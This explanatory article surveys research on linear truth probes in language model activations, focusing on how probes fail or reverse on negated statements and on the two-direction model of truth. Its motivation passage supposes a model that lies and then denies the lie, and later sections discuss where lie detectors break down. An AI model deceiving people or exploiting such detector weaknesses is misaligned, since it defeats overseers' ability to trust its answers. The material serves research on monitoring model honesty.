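# Negation, conjunction and logical structure in language models' internal representations of truth

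## What does it mean to read truth from a model's activations?

A truth probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a sentence is true from a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing the sentence. Its only input is a few thousand of these numbers from somewhere in the middle of the network, which is often enough for short factual sentences. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe on activations from Meta's openly available Llama-3.1-8B, using statements such as "The salmon is a fish". All four perfectly separated true from false statements that were not in the training data.

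Much of the interest comes from lie detection. A model that has just produced a lie may well produce a denial when asked about it, so Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, look for a detector that doesn't rely on the model's outputs. Such a detector would have to handle ordinary language, which is full of "not", "and", "or" and nested clauses. Because "not", "and" and "or" change the truth of a sentence in a regular way, they are also useful for testing what a probe has picked up.

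### From a sentence to a list of numbers

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in this model. Each layer adds the results of two steps to the vectors. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

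Each layer adds to a token's vector instead of replacing it, so the vector is a running sum of the layers' contributions so far, called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2021 to treat it as the main channel through which information moves up the network. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a paper on a tool for locating and editing facts in models, describes the field as having coalesced around that view. Here, an activation is the residual-stream vector for one token at one layer. A ten-token sentence run through 32 layers produces 320 activations, and anyone training a probe has to choose which of them to use.

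Researchers usually read the vector at a statement's last token, because it is the first position with access to the whole sentence. Each token in these models attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vector at "Paris" in "The city of Paris is in France." cannot contain anything about the word "France". In the datasets used in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), every statement ends in a full stop, so the probe always reads the same token, and any difference between the vectors it reads must come from earlier in the sentence.

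The last token can hold information about the whole statement, but it may not. Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested this in *The Geometry of Truth* by patching, which here meant copying activations from a run on a true statement into a run on a nearly identical false one and checking whether the model's answer changed. In LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B, they found information about the whole statement at the closing punctuation mark. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, they found it there for statements about cities but not for Spanish–English translations. The final token is therefore a sensible default, but a probe that fails there may have missed information located elsewhere, as Poulis and colleagues note about their own results.

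To choose a layer, Bürger and colleagues measure how far apart the true and false activations are on average at each layer, relative to the scatter within each group. They use the layer where this ratio is highest, which is layer 12 in LLaMA3-8B. Poulis and colleagues instead train a separate probe at every layer.

Reading truth from a model's activations requires access to its internals, so researchers use open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. Poulis and colleagues used models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and Bao and colleagues used models with up to 70 billion. Neither group could test whether the largest commercial systems behave the same way.

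### The statements

The standard training data consist of short sentences from fixed templates. For the best-known set, Marks and Tegmark filled in "The city of [city] is in [country]" from a database of world cities. They kept cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants and dropped city-states and names that two cities share. Each city appears once with its own country and once with a wrong one. They drew the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country occurs among the true statements, because otherwise a probe could have learned, say, that sentences ending in "China" tend to be true. Bürger and colleagues combined this set with five others:

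| Topic | Statements | Example | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Locations of cities | 1,496 | The city of Bhopal is in India. | true |
| Spanish–English translations | 354 | The Spanish word 'uno' means 'one'. | true |
| Chemical symbols | 186 | Indium has the symbol As. | false |
| Classes of animals | 164 | The giant anteater is a fish. | false |
| Home countries of inventors | 406 | Galileo Galilei lived in Italy. | true |
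| Scientific facts | 561 | The moon orbits around the Earth. | true |

Only the last set has no fixed template. Even data this simple contain some noise. Because people share names, for example, Bao and colleagues put "The inventor" in front of each name in the set about home countries.

Each set has a negated twin, which Bürger and colleagues either took from earlier work or made by inserting "not" into every sentence and flipping its label. The polarity of a statement is whether it is affirmative or negated, and its core proposition is what remains when the "not" goes. With two countries and one city there are four combinations:

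| Core proposition | Affirmative | Negated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| true | The city of Paris is in France. (true) | The city of Paris is not in France. (false) |
| false | The city of Paris is in Australia. (false) | The city of Paris is not in Australia. (true) |

"True" here means factually correct, so statements are labelled according to facts about the world, not the model. Marks and Tegmark say that their statements are too simple and uncontroversial to separate truth from related properties such as being widely believed. Bao and colleagues suspect that probes capture some overlap between truth and such properties.

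### Fitting a probe

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the general idea: train a classifier to predict some property of the text from a model's internal representations of it. Poulis and colleagues' version for truth is typical. Their copy of the city data has 1,594 statements, half of them true. They run each statement through the model, save the activation at the final token for the layer in question, and set aside 478 statements for testing. From the other 1,116 they compute the mean activation μ and subtract it from every activation *h*. Then they fit a classifier that assigns each statement the probability

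σ(*w* · (*h* − μ)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

This is logistic regression. The vector *w* holds one weight for each of the 4,096 entries, the dot product adds up the weighted entries, and σ converts the sum to a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. Geometrically, *w* is an arrow in activation space, and a statement's score depends on how far its activation lies along that arrow. Poulis and colleagues call *w* the truth direction at that layer.

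Subtracting μ, known as centring, removes whatever all the activations have in common. Bürger and colleagues centre each dataset separately, which removes the difference between sentences about chemistry and sentences about cities and leaves mostly the differences within a topic. They also centre the negated version of each dataset separately.

A mass-mean probe needs no training. Its direction is the mean activation of true statements minus the mean activation of false ones, θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻. *Latent Fact-Checking* (2026) estimates a direction this way and classifies claims by projecting their last-token activations onto it. Marks and Tegmark showed that if true and false activations form two Gaussian clouds with the same covariance matrix Σ, then with unlimited data logistic regression finds a multiple of Σ⁻¹θ. This direction tilts away from directions in which activations vary a lot for unrelated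 reasons. The tilt helps to classify statements, but it can move the probe away from the direction the model itself uses.

There is some evidence that models use the truth directions that probes find. Marks and Tegmark added probe directions to a model's activations while it judged Spanish–English translations, to see whether it would treat false statements as true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, with probes trained on statements about cities and their negations, the mass-mean direction scored 0.85 and the logistic-regression direction 0.33, although the two kinds of probe classified the translations about equally well. A probe's high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model uses what the probe found.

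The third common type of probe is a multilayer perceptron, a small neural network. Azaria and Mitchell's early truth probe, as *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes it, passes the activation through layers of 256, 128 and 64 units to a single output. Such a probe can draw curved boundaries between true and false, so it need not correspond to any single direction. The usual criticism of this flexibility is that a large probe may learn the task by itself, as *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) warns, and then its success reveals little about the model. The extra flexibility also does not seem to help much with detecting truth. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared several types of probe, and the linear ones trained on labels outperformed the multilayer perceptron.

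(All of these need labels. Contrast-Consistent Search, or CCS, looks for a truth direction without them by requiring opposite answers on a statement and its negation.)

To test whether the probe itself was creating the distinction, Bao and colleagues replaced the trained weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones and repeated the experiment on the animal statements. Probes that had been perfect on the trained model now performed at or near chance, so the separation must come from what the model acquired in training. It is less clear why training produces it. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose one explanation in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. If true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false near false, then separating the two helps a model predict what comes next. A one-layer toy model developed a linear separation under these conditions,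 which shows that the mechanism is possible, but larger models may develop the separation in other ways.

### Scoring a probe

The usual score is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. With two true and two false statements there are four pairs to compare:

| Scores of the true statements | Scores of the false statements | Pairs in the right order | AUROC |
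| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9, 0.7 | 0.4, 0.2 | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| 0.9, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.4 | 2 of 4 | 0.5 |
| 0.3, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.6 | 0 of 4 | 0 |

The AUROC of 0 in the last row is as far from guessing as an AUROC of 1. The probe separates the two groups perfectly but ranks them in the wrong order, so reversing its scores would correct every ranking. This means the probe relies on something closely tied to truth, but the relationship is reversed on these particular statements.

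AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks statements, whereas accuracy also depends on the cut-off between "true" and "false", so the two can differ widely. Bürger and colleagues report a classifier that labelled about 200 false city statements as true and made no other errors, while its AUROC on the same data was 1.0. The direction ranked the statements correctly, but the cut-off, which came from other topics, was wrong. Results also depend on what a paper counts as success. Bao and colleagues say that a probe generalises to a new type of statement if its AUROC exceeds 0.5, which is a low standard because random ranking would score about 0.5.

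### What the logical words do to truth

Write P and Q for two claims, for instance "the city of Paris is in France" and "the city of Dortmund is in Germany". Logic fixes the truth of their combinations as follows, with "or" in the inclusive sense of "at least one":

| P | Q | not P | P and Q | P or Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| true | true | false | true | true |
| true | false | false | false | true |
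| false | true | true | false | true |
| false | false | true | false | false |

These connectives are truth-functional, meaning the truth of the whole depends only on the truth of the parts. Most ways of joining sentences are not truth-functional. For example, "Paris is in France because Dortmund is in Germany" is false even though both parts are true, while other "because" sentences with two true parts are true.

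Some columns are harder for a probe than others. Consider a probe that ignores the connective and counts how many of the two claims are true. It scores true "and" statements 2 and false ones 1 or 0, and it scores true "or" statements 2 or 1 and false ones 0, so its AUROC is 1 on each type. No single cut-off works for both types, so its accuracy on a mixture would be lower. Making a part true never makes an "and" or "or" statement false, so a probe can rank these statements well while ignoring the connective. On "not" statements, counting true claims gives an AUROC of 0, because true statements score 0 and false ones score 1.

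Negation is also a sharp test because inserting "not" can separate truth from properties that usually accompany it, while keeping the topic and almost all the vocabulary the same. In ordinary text, true sentences tend to be more probable than false ones and to pair things that belong together, like Paris and France. Training a probe only on affirmative sentences does not favor truth over these properties, because they fit the labels nearly as well. By contrast, "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is true, although it pairs two places that have little to do with each other and is unlikely to be written. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a feature like "close association" could correlate positively with truth on the city statements and negatively on their negations.

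Some probes have been trained only on likely and unlikely text, with no reference to truth. They did well on the Spanish translations, where probability and truth have a correlation of 0.95, and worse than chance on datasets where the two are negatively correlated. Someone who tested them only on the translations could have mistaken them for truth probes. Early probes trained on affirmative statements had a similar problem, since they failed on negated ones.

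Checking that a probe's answer flips under negation does not distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for popular belief. If most people believe a claim, most people disbelieve its negation, so both probes would change their answers when "not" is added. On templated facts about cities and chemical symbols, the two probes never disagree.

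## What happens when a truth probe meets the word "not"?

Two philosophers discovered truth probes' trouble with negation in 2023, when they rebuilt an existing probe and tested it on sentences containing "not". Azaria and Mitchell (2023) had introduced the original probe about two months earlier in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*.

### Azaria and Mitchell's classifier

Azaria and Mitchell expected truth to be represented in a model's activations because it helps to predict text. After the sentence "The sun orbits the Earth", a likely continuation is that people used to believe this. After "The Earth orbits the sun", the text is more likely to go on to the other planets. A model that predicts both continuations well needs some internal representation of whether the sentence was true.

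To look for that trace, Azaria and Mitchell wrote 6,084 statements on six topics. For five of the topics they started from a table of facts, such as the chemical elements and their atomic numbers. A true statement pairs an element with its own number, and a false one pairs it with a number from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). For the sixth topic, scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and then for the opposite of each. Two people checked these statements, and Azaria and Mitchell dropped the 48 statements that either checker questioned.

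Their classifier is the small multilayer perceptron described earlier. They trained it on activations from five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed by learning what true sentences about, say, animals look like. They did this with two of Meta's open models, OPT-6.7b and LLaMA2-7b, at five layers from the middle of the network to the end. The table gives accuracy on each held-out topic at the best of these layers, which was layer 20 for OPT-6.7b and layer 16 for LLaMA2-7b, out of 32 in each model.

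| Held-out topic | Statements | OPT-6.7b | LLaMA2-7b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cities | 1,458 | 81% | 92% |
| Inventions | 876 | 73% | 89% |
| Chemical elements | 930 | 62% | 69% |
| Animals | 1,008 | 61% | 78% |
| Companies | 1,200 | 81% | 87% |
| Scientific facts | 612 | 68% | 83% |
| Average | | 71% | 83% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Prompting OPT-6.7b with a few labelled examples and asking whether a statement was true gave about 54%, so the classifier found information that the model's own answers did not convey. The classifier was also not just memorising, since it reached 62.5% on its own training data when Azaria and Mitchell retrained it with shuffled labels, compared with 86.4% with the real labels.

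These statements hardly ever contain a negation. Even ChatGPT's "opposites" tend to swap a word, turning "The sky is often cloudy when it's going to rain" into "The sky is often clear when it's going to rain". Azaria and Mitchell also printed the classifier's scores for a few extra sentences, two of them negated. "Humans don't need water" got 0.03 and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress" got 0.08. Both low scores are correct because both sentences are false. But the list has no true negated sentence, so a classifier that gave every negated sentence a low score would also have scored these two correctly.

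### Levinstein and Herrmann's test

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, supplied the missing negated sentences. They chose negation because, in the formal theory of belief, anyone who assigns a probability to a claim also assigns one to its negation. If a probe reads off a model's beliefs, its outputs for a statement and for that statement's negation should be consistent with each other.

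They rebuilt the classifier for a larger model, LLaMA 30b, which has 60 layers, and trained it at layers 52, 56 and 60. They also added a seventh dataset, of 10,000 statements about capitals, and kept the best of ten probes for each dataset and layer, whereas Azaria and Mitchell had averaged three. They read the activation at the last word instead of the full stop, a choice that had made little difference in initial tests. On affirmative statements the rebuilt probes worked about as well as the originals, with accuracies from 69% on chemical elements to 97% on capitals. The high score on capitals is partly due to their overlap with the statements about cities.

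Then they negated some of the statements about scientific facts and companies, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half the statements in each negated set are true. In one version of the test, the probes trained only on affirmative statements from the other six topics. In the other, they trained on all seven affirmative sets, including the affirmative versions of the test statements, and on the negated statements from the other negated topic.

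| Test statements | Negated statements in training | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facts | none | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Negated facts | none | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| Negated facts | about companies | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |
| Companies | none | 74.2% | 76.6% | 72.2% |
| Negated companies | none | 43.1% | 46.0% | 55.5% |
| Negated companies | about facts | 59.6% | 62.9% | 56.7% |

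Without negations in training, five of the six results on negated statements are below 50%. The company results are close to guessing, since random guesses on the 550 negated company statements would usually score between 46% and 54%. The results on facts are clearly lower. A probe that is right on 81% of affirmative statements would be right on only 19% of negated ones if it gave each the same answer as its affirmative version, and 37% is between that and guessing.

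Training on some negated statements helped, but not much. The best result was 63%, on statements whose affirmative versions the probe had already seen with their labels. One possible reason is that the 550 negated company statements made up only about 3% of the training data, since the seven affirmative sets total about 16,000 statements. A probe could get every negated training statement wrong and still do well overall.

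### Success, guessing and reversal

A probe that scores 50% on negated statements performs at chance, while one that scores 5% still separates true statements from false ones but reverses the labels. Papers often describe both results as a failure to generalise. An AUROC near 1 indicates success, one near 0.5 indicates chance performance, and one well below 0.5 indicates reversal.

Reversal is also better evidence of what the probe has learned. Suppose a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities is tested on two negated ones, "The city of Paris is not in Australia" (true) and "The city of Paris is not in France" (false). The table shows the scores it would give for each of three properties it might have learned, all of which fit the affirmative training data perfectly.

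| What the probe responds to | "not in Australia" (true) | "not in France" (false) | Result on negated statements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The statement is true | high | low | success |
| The statement is true and contains no negation | low | low | guessing |
| The city and the country belong together | low | high | reversal |

Levinstein and Herrmann list the property in the middle row among the things their probes might have picked up instead of truth. It can't fully explain their results on facts, because it would give 50% and they found 37%. Something like the property in the bottom row must have contributed.

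A clean example of reversal comes from later work. When Poulis and colleagues trained probes on simple affirmative facts, the probes were nearly perfect on other affirmative facts from layer 4 onwards. In layers 4 to 10, however, their AUROC on the negated versions was close to 0, and only in the middle layers did they begin to rank negated statements correctly. (How far this depends on the layer and the model is a question of its own.)

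The reversal shows that the activations carry a strong signal about the core proposition and that the probe reads it with the wrong sign. It doesn't show that the model has computed whether the negated sentence is true, because a probe would reverse perfectly at a layer that held information about whether Paris is in France but had not yet used the "not".

Flipping the answers of a probe that reverses on negated statements does not always repair it, because this requires knowing which statements are negated. On a set that mixes affirmative and negated statements equally, a probe that is perfect on the affirmative half and perfectly reversed on the negated half gets 50% accuracy. Its AUROC is also 0.5 if it gives the same high and low scores in both halves. It ranks the quarter of true–false pairs that are both affirmative correctly and the quarter that are both negated wrongly. The remaining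 half pair an affirmative statement with a negated one, and their scores tie. A pooled score can therefore make a reversal look like guessing, so when a paper reports only an average, readers need separate figures for affirmative and negated statements to tell the two apart.

### Marks and Tegmark's transfer experiments

The three outcomes have a simple geometric counterpart. Let θ₁ be the mass-mean direction for affirmative statements and θ₂ the one for their negations. A probe that uses θ₁ scores the average true negated statement above the average false one by

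θ₁ · θ₂ = |θ₁| |θ₂| cos φ,

where φ is the angle between the two vectors. If they point in similar directions, the difference is positive and the probe tends to succeed. If they are at right angles it is zero and the probe guesses. If they point in opposite directions it is negative and the answers come out reversed.

Marks and Tegmark found all three arrangements in *The Geometry of Truth*. They centred the affirmative and negated statements separately, then plotted activations along the two directions in which they varied most. At layer 12 of LLaMA-13B, the vectors for the city statements and the Spanish–English translations were each approximately at right angles to the vectors for their negations. The vectors for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" pointed in nearly opposite directions. Neither of these statements contains "not", so an ordinary word that swaps which statements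 are true can also cause a reversal. Probes trained on the city statements transferred poorly to their negations, as did probes trained on "larger than" to "smaller than", which is what the angles suggest.

For cities, the angle also changed with depth. In early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the vectors for affirmative and negated statements pointed in opposite directions. They then rotated to right angles and eventually lined up. Marks and Tegmark suggest that early layers represent something like close association, while later layers bring out a more abstract feature that corresponds to truth in both kinds of statement. Their interpretation is based on two-dimensional plots, which leave out most of the variation in the activations, but it agrees with the change that Poulis and colleagues later measured with AUROC.

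We can learn little about a model from a probe that does no better than chance on negated statements. When the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements are at right angles, true and false statements can separate cleanly within each set, but a probe trained on affirmative statements doesn't use the direction that separates the negated ones.

The obvious remedy is to train probes on both affirmative and negated statements. In a later version of the paper, which used LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Marks and Tegmark compared probes trained on single datasets with probes trained on datasets combined with their opposites, averaging accuracy over the test sets. Adding the negated city statements to the affirmative ones improved the average, mostly because the probes did better on negated translations. The probes had therefore learned something about negated sentences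 that carried over from geography to vocabulary.

More surprisingly, probes trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" number comparisons together classified the Spanish translations with more than 95% accuracy in both of the larger models, whichever method Marks and Tegmark used to fit them. A probe that had learned only about the size of numbers should have failed on translations. Transfer was generally better in the larger models. One exception, which Marks and Tegmark could not explain, was that mass-mean probes trained on city statements and their negations did poorly in the 70B model.

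### Does a failed probe mean that the model has no representation of truth?

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that their probes had probably learned some other feature that goes along with truth in the training statements, rather than a representation of truth itself. They compared this to an image classifier trained to tell cows from camels on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, which then mistakes a cow on a beach for a camel.

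They accept that more negated training data would probably produce better probes, but object that this rules out only one of the properties a probe might detect instead of truth. A probe might still detect whether a statement is widely believed, easy to check online, or the kind of thing a textbook contains. People can reliably label only statements whose truth or falsity is clear, and for those statements these properties nearly always agree with truth. Separating them from truth would take statements such as "France is hexagonal" or "We are morally responsible for our choices", whose labels people would dispute.

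This conclusion is about probes, not models. In the same paper, Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a system that predicts the next word could have beliefs, because keeping track of what is true may be a good way to predict words. They leave whether language models do this as an empirical question.

Their experiment may also not have given the probes a fair chance. They chose late layers because they expected a model to judge truth only after processing grammar. But in Azaria and Mitchell's results for LLaMA2-7b, average accuracy fell from 83% at the middle layer to 71% at the last. When Bao and colleagues studied the same question, the best layers were 12 or 13 in Llama-2-7B and 13B, and 33 in Llama-3.1-70B. The results from layers 52 to 60 of LLaMA 30b therefore don't show that probes on its middle layers would do no better.

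Bao and colleagues question the conclusion more directly. They hypothesize that whether a probe still works on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe. To test this, they trained probes on the affirmative statements of each topic and tested them on the negated ones, across a range of models. The facts stay the same and only the sentence form changes.

Retraining gives the best evidence that a probe can fail even when the model has a usable truth signal. If probes trained on one kind of statement fail on another, but a single direction trained on both kinds works for both, then the signal was there all along and the original training data didn't single it out. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports this pattern in Llama-3.3-70B, for kinds of lying rather than negation. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on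 a set of ordinary truth datasets, which means it tended to rank false statements above true ones. But probes trained on all the domains together did well on each. For negation, Bürger and colleagues explain the same pattern with two directions, only one of which changes sign when a statement is negated.

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a pattern of activations should count as a model's representation of truth only if the model uses it. They imagine someone who forecasts share prices by listening to an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but the uncle doesn't believe them or act on them when he buys shares. In the same way, a probe could extract correct answers from activations without revealing anything the model itself uses.

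Marks and Tegmark's interventions test this. The table shows how far adding a probe direction made the model treat false Spanish translations as true, on the same 0-to-1 scale as before. It compares directions from single datasets with directions from statements and their opposites.

| Training statements | Logistic regression, 13B | Mass-mean, 13B | Logistic regression, 70B | Mass-mean, 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
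| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

For cities, training on the negations as well produced directions that influenced the model's answers more in every column. For number comparisons, training on the opposites as well reduced the influence, sharply in the 13B model, even though the probes became better at classifying translations. Marks and Tegmark call this surprising and do not have an explanation. Training on opposites therefore does not reliably find the direction the model uses, even where it improves accuracy.

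The interventions are also less specific to truth than one would like. A mass-mean direction computed from likely and unlikely text, without truth labels, scored 0.70 in the 13B model, close to the 0.77 from city statements. This may be because truth and probability are closely correlated in the translations. But a modified form of Levinstein and Herrmann's worry remains, since a direction can influence the model's verdicts without being a direction for truth.

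The same worry applies to later probes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight probes from earlier work on 8,916 answers that three models gave while playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the true and false answers came from the same character. The paper calls for training data that separates truth from the properties that usually accompany it.

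## Why would a probe give reversed answers on negated statements?

A probe trained on affirmative statements can give reversed answers on negated ones if the activations carry two signals about truth and the stronger one changes sign under negation. Marks and Tegmark sketched this idea in *The Geometry of Truth*. If the feature that keeps its sign is more prominent, true and false statements separate in the same direction whether or not they are negated. If a feature that changes sign, such as close association, is more prominent, affirmative and negated statements separate in opposite directions. If both features are prominent, the two directions are at right angles. Bürger and colleagues later turned this into an equation, estimated its terms, and tested it on topics they had left out of the fit.

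### An equation with two truth directions

The equation uses two labels for each statement. The truth label τ is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. The polarity label *p* is +1 if the statement is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. The activation is then approximately

activation ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·*p*·t_P.

Here μ is the mean activation of the dataset that the statement comes from. The vectors t_G and t_P have as many entries as the activation, 4,096 in LLaMA3-8B. The general truth direction t_G is added for every true statement and subtracted for every false one. The sign of the polarity-sensitive truth direction t_P depends on the product of the two labels, so it points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

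| Statement | τ | *p* | τ·*p* | Activation minus μ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The city of Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | +1 | t_G + t_P |
| The city of Paris is in Australia. | −1 | +1 | −1 | −t_G − t_P |
| The city of Paris is not in Australia. | +1 | −1 | −1 | t_G − t_P |
| The city of Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | +1 | −t_G + t_P |

The product τ·*p* is +1 for both sentences that put Paris together with France, so it gives the truth of the core proposition. (Whether that is also what t_P represents inside the model is a separate question.)

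The equation has no separate term for the word "not", although inserting it surely changes the activation. The affirmative and negated statements about cities count as two datasets, each with its own mean μ, so whatever all the negated statements have in common is part of their μ and does not appear in the other terms. The polarity direction, which separates negated from affirmative statements whether or not they are true, is therefore different from t_P, despite the similar names.

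Everything else that distinguishes one statement from another, such as which city it mentions, counts as error.

### Fitting the two vectors

Bürger and colleagues choose t_G and t_P to minimize the sum of squared distances between the real and approximated activations. The unknown vectors enter the equation linearly, so this is an ordinary least-squares problem that can be solved with a formula, without iterative training.

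When half the statements in each dataset are true, the formula reduces to averages. Let Δ_A be the mass-mean direction for affirmative statements, averaged over topics, and Δ_N the one for negated statements. Subtracting the rows of the table above from each other gives Δ_A = 2(t_G + t_P) and Δ_N = 2(t_G − t_P). Solving for the two unknowns gives

t_G = (Δ_A + Δ_N) / 4 and t_P = (Δ_A − Δ_N) / 4.

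So t_G points along the part that the two mass-mean directions share, and t_P points along the part where they differ. In a two-dimensional example, if Δ_A = (2, 3) and Δ_N = (2, −3), then t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 1.5).

On a single topic, the equation always reproduces the averages exactly, because any two vectors can be written as the sum and difference of two others. Finding a t_G and a t_P for one topic is therefore not evidence for the equation. The equation could be wrong in assuming that the same two vectors work for every topic.

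Bürger and colleagues include an equal number of statements from each dataset because the statements about cities, by far the largest set, would otherwise outweigh the rest. After they removed everything along t_G and t_P from the activations, a new direction could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. The model apparently has features that track truth within a single topic, and a fit dominated by cities would mix them into t_G.

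### When the answers reverse

Consider a mass-mean probe trained only on affirmative statements. Its direction is proportional to t_G + t_P, and the mass-mean direction for negated statements is proportional to t_G − t_P. As before, the sign of their product decides between success and reversal:

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

The two cross terms cancel, so this holds whatever the angle between t_G and t_P, and the sign depends only on which of the two is longer. The table works this out with t_G set to length 1. Its angles are between the affirmative and negated truth directions, and they assume that t_G and t_P are perpendicular.

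| Length of t_G | Length of t_P | Product | Angle | Result on negated statements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 53° | success |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 90° | guessing |
| 1 | 1.5 | −1.25 | 113° | reversal |

On affirmative statements, the same product is |t_G + t_P|², which is never negative. With perpendicular vectors, it is 1.25, 2 and 3.25 in the three rows. A longer t_P therefore makes the probe look better on affirmative statements, which it was trained on, while pushing it towards reversed answers on negated ones. Testing only on affirmative statements would not reveal this.

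The bottom row corresponds to the toy vectors t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 1.5). The probe's direction is then (1, 1.5), and the four Paris statements get these scores:

| Statement | Position | Score along t_G + t_P | Score along t_G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| in France (true) | (1, 1.5) | 3.25 | 1 |
| in Australia (false) | (−1, −1.5) | −3.25 | −1 |
| not in Australia (true) | (1, −1.5) | −1.25 | 1 |
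| not in France (false) | (−1, 1.5) | 1.25 | −1 |

The probe classifies the affirmative pair correctly by a wide margin and the negated pair incorrectly by a narrower one. Pooling the four scores gives an AUROC of 0.75, which hides the reversal. A probe that used t_G alone would classify all four statements correctly.

The equation gives only average scores. How many individual statements end up in the wrong order also depends on how widely the scores scatter around those averages, so the same two vectors can produce a near-perfect reversal or something that a reader might take for noisy guessing. If the scatter along the probe's direction follows a normal distribution, the AUROC on negated statements in the reversal example is 0.02 when the standard deviation is half the length of t_G, 0.16 when it equals that length, and 0.31 when it is double.

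The difference of squares is a derivation from the equation of Bürger and colleagues, not a measurement, and it applies exactly only to mass-mean probes. Logistic regression can behave differently. For Gaussian clouds with a common covariance matrix Σ, its direction is a multiple of Σ⁻¹(t_G + t_P), and the product becomes

t_G · Σ⁻¹t_G − t_P · Σ⁻¹t_P.

This is still a difference of squares, but each length is now divided by the standard deviation of the activations along its direction. If the lengths are again 1 and 1.5, and the standard deviations are 1 along t_G and 2 along t_P, the product is 1 − 2.25/4 ≈ 0.44. Logistic regression would then succeed on the same data where the mass-mean probe reverses. If the activations instead varied more along t_G than along t_P, logistic regression would be more prone to reverse than the mass-mean probe.

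Even that formula doesn't always apply. When a straight boundary separates the training data perfectly, logistic regression without a penalty on large weights converges to the boundary with the widest margin, as Marks and Tegmark note in *The Geometry of Truth*. The result then depends on the few statements closest to the boundary. The derivation also can't be used to predict how Azaria and Mitchell's classifier should behave on negated statements, because that classifier's boundaries can be curved.

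### Do the two vectors carry over to new topics?

Bürger and colleagues tested the assumption that every topic shares the same two vectors, t_G and t_P. They fitted the vectors on all topics but one, then scored the affirmative and negated statements from the remaining topic. They repeated this for each topic and averaged over ten random samples of the training data. The results for LLaMA3-8B were as follows.

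| Direction | AUROC on affirmative statements | AUROC on negated statements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| t_G | close to 1 | close to 1 |
| t_P | close to 1 | close to 0 |

The bottom right cell is the most informative because it shows a near-perfect reversal on a topic that was not used to fit the probe. The sign therefore changes consistently across topics.

Both directions separate affirmative statements almost perfectly, so affirmative training data alone can't tell a probe how much of each to use.

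With all topics plotted together, t_G reached an AUROC of 0.98 on an equal mix of affirmative and negated statements. However, Bürger and colleagues report that it failed to accurately separate true from false statements about inventors' home countries, whether affirmative or negated, and probably also failed for scientific facts. One of the inventor statements is "Gideon Sundback did not live in the U.S.", which is labeled true in their data.

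### How much of the truth signal do two directions cover?

Even with good scores along t_G and t_P, there could be other truth directions of similar importance. Bürger and colleagues looked for them using principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction that captures the most remaining variation, and so on.

Before applying principal component analysis, they centred each dataset and averaged its true statements and its false statements separately. This gave 24 averaged vectors, one for each combination of six topics, two polarities and two truth values, and removed most of the variation unrelated to truth. The first two components explained more than 60% of the variance among these vectors, but only about 10% of the variance in the raw activations. Most of what an activation at this layer encodes is therefore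 unrelated to whether the statement is true.

The first component had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with t_G, and the second had 0.97 with t_P. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, while two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions would have a cosine close to 0. The high similarities are partly expected, because the least-squares fit and the component analysis both use the averages of true and false statements. If the equation held exactly and t_G and t_P were perpendicular, the components would have to coincide with them. The component analysis adds the finding that no other truth-related direction shared by the topics accounts for more variance than these two.

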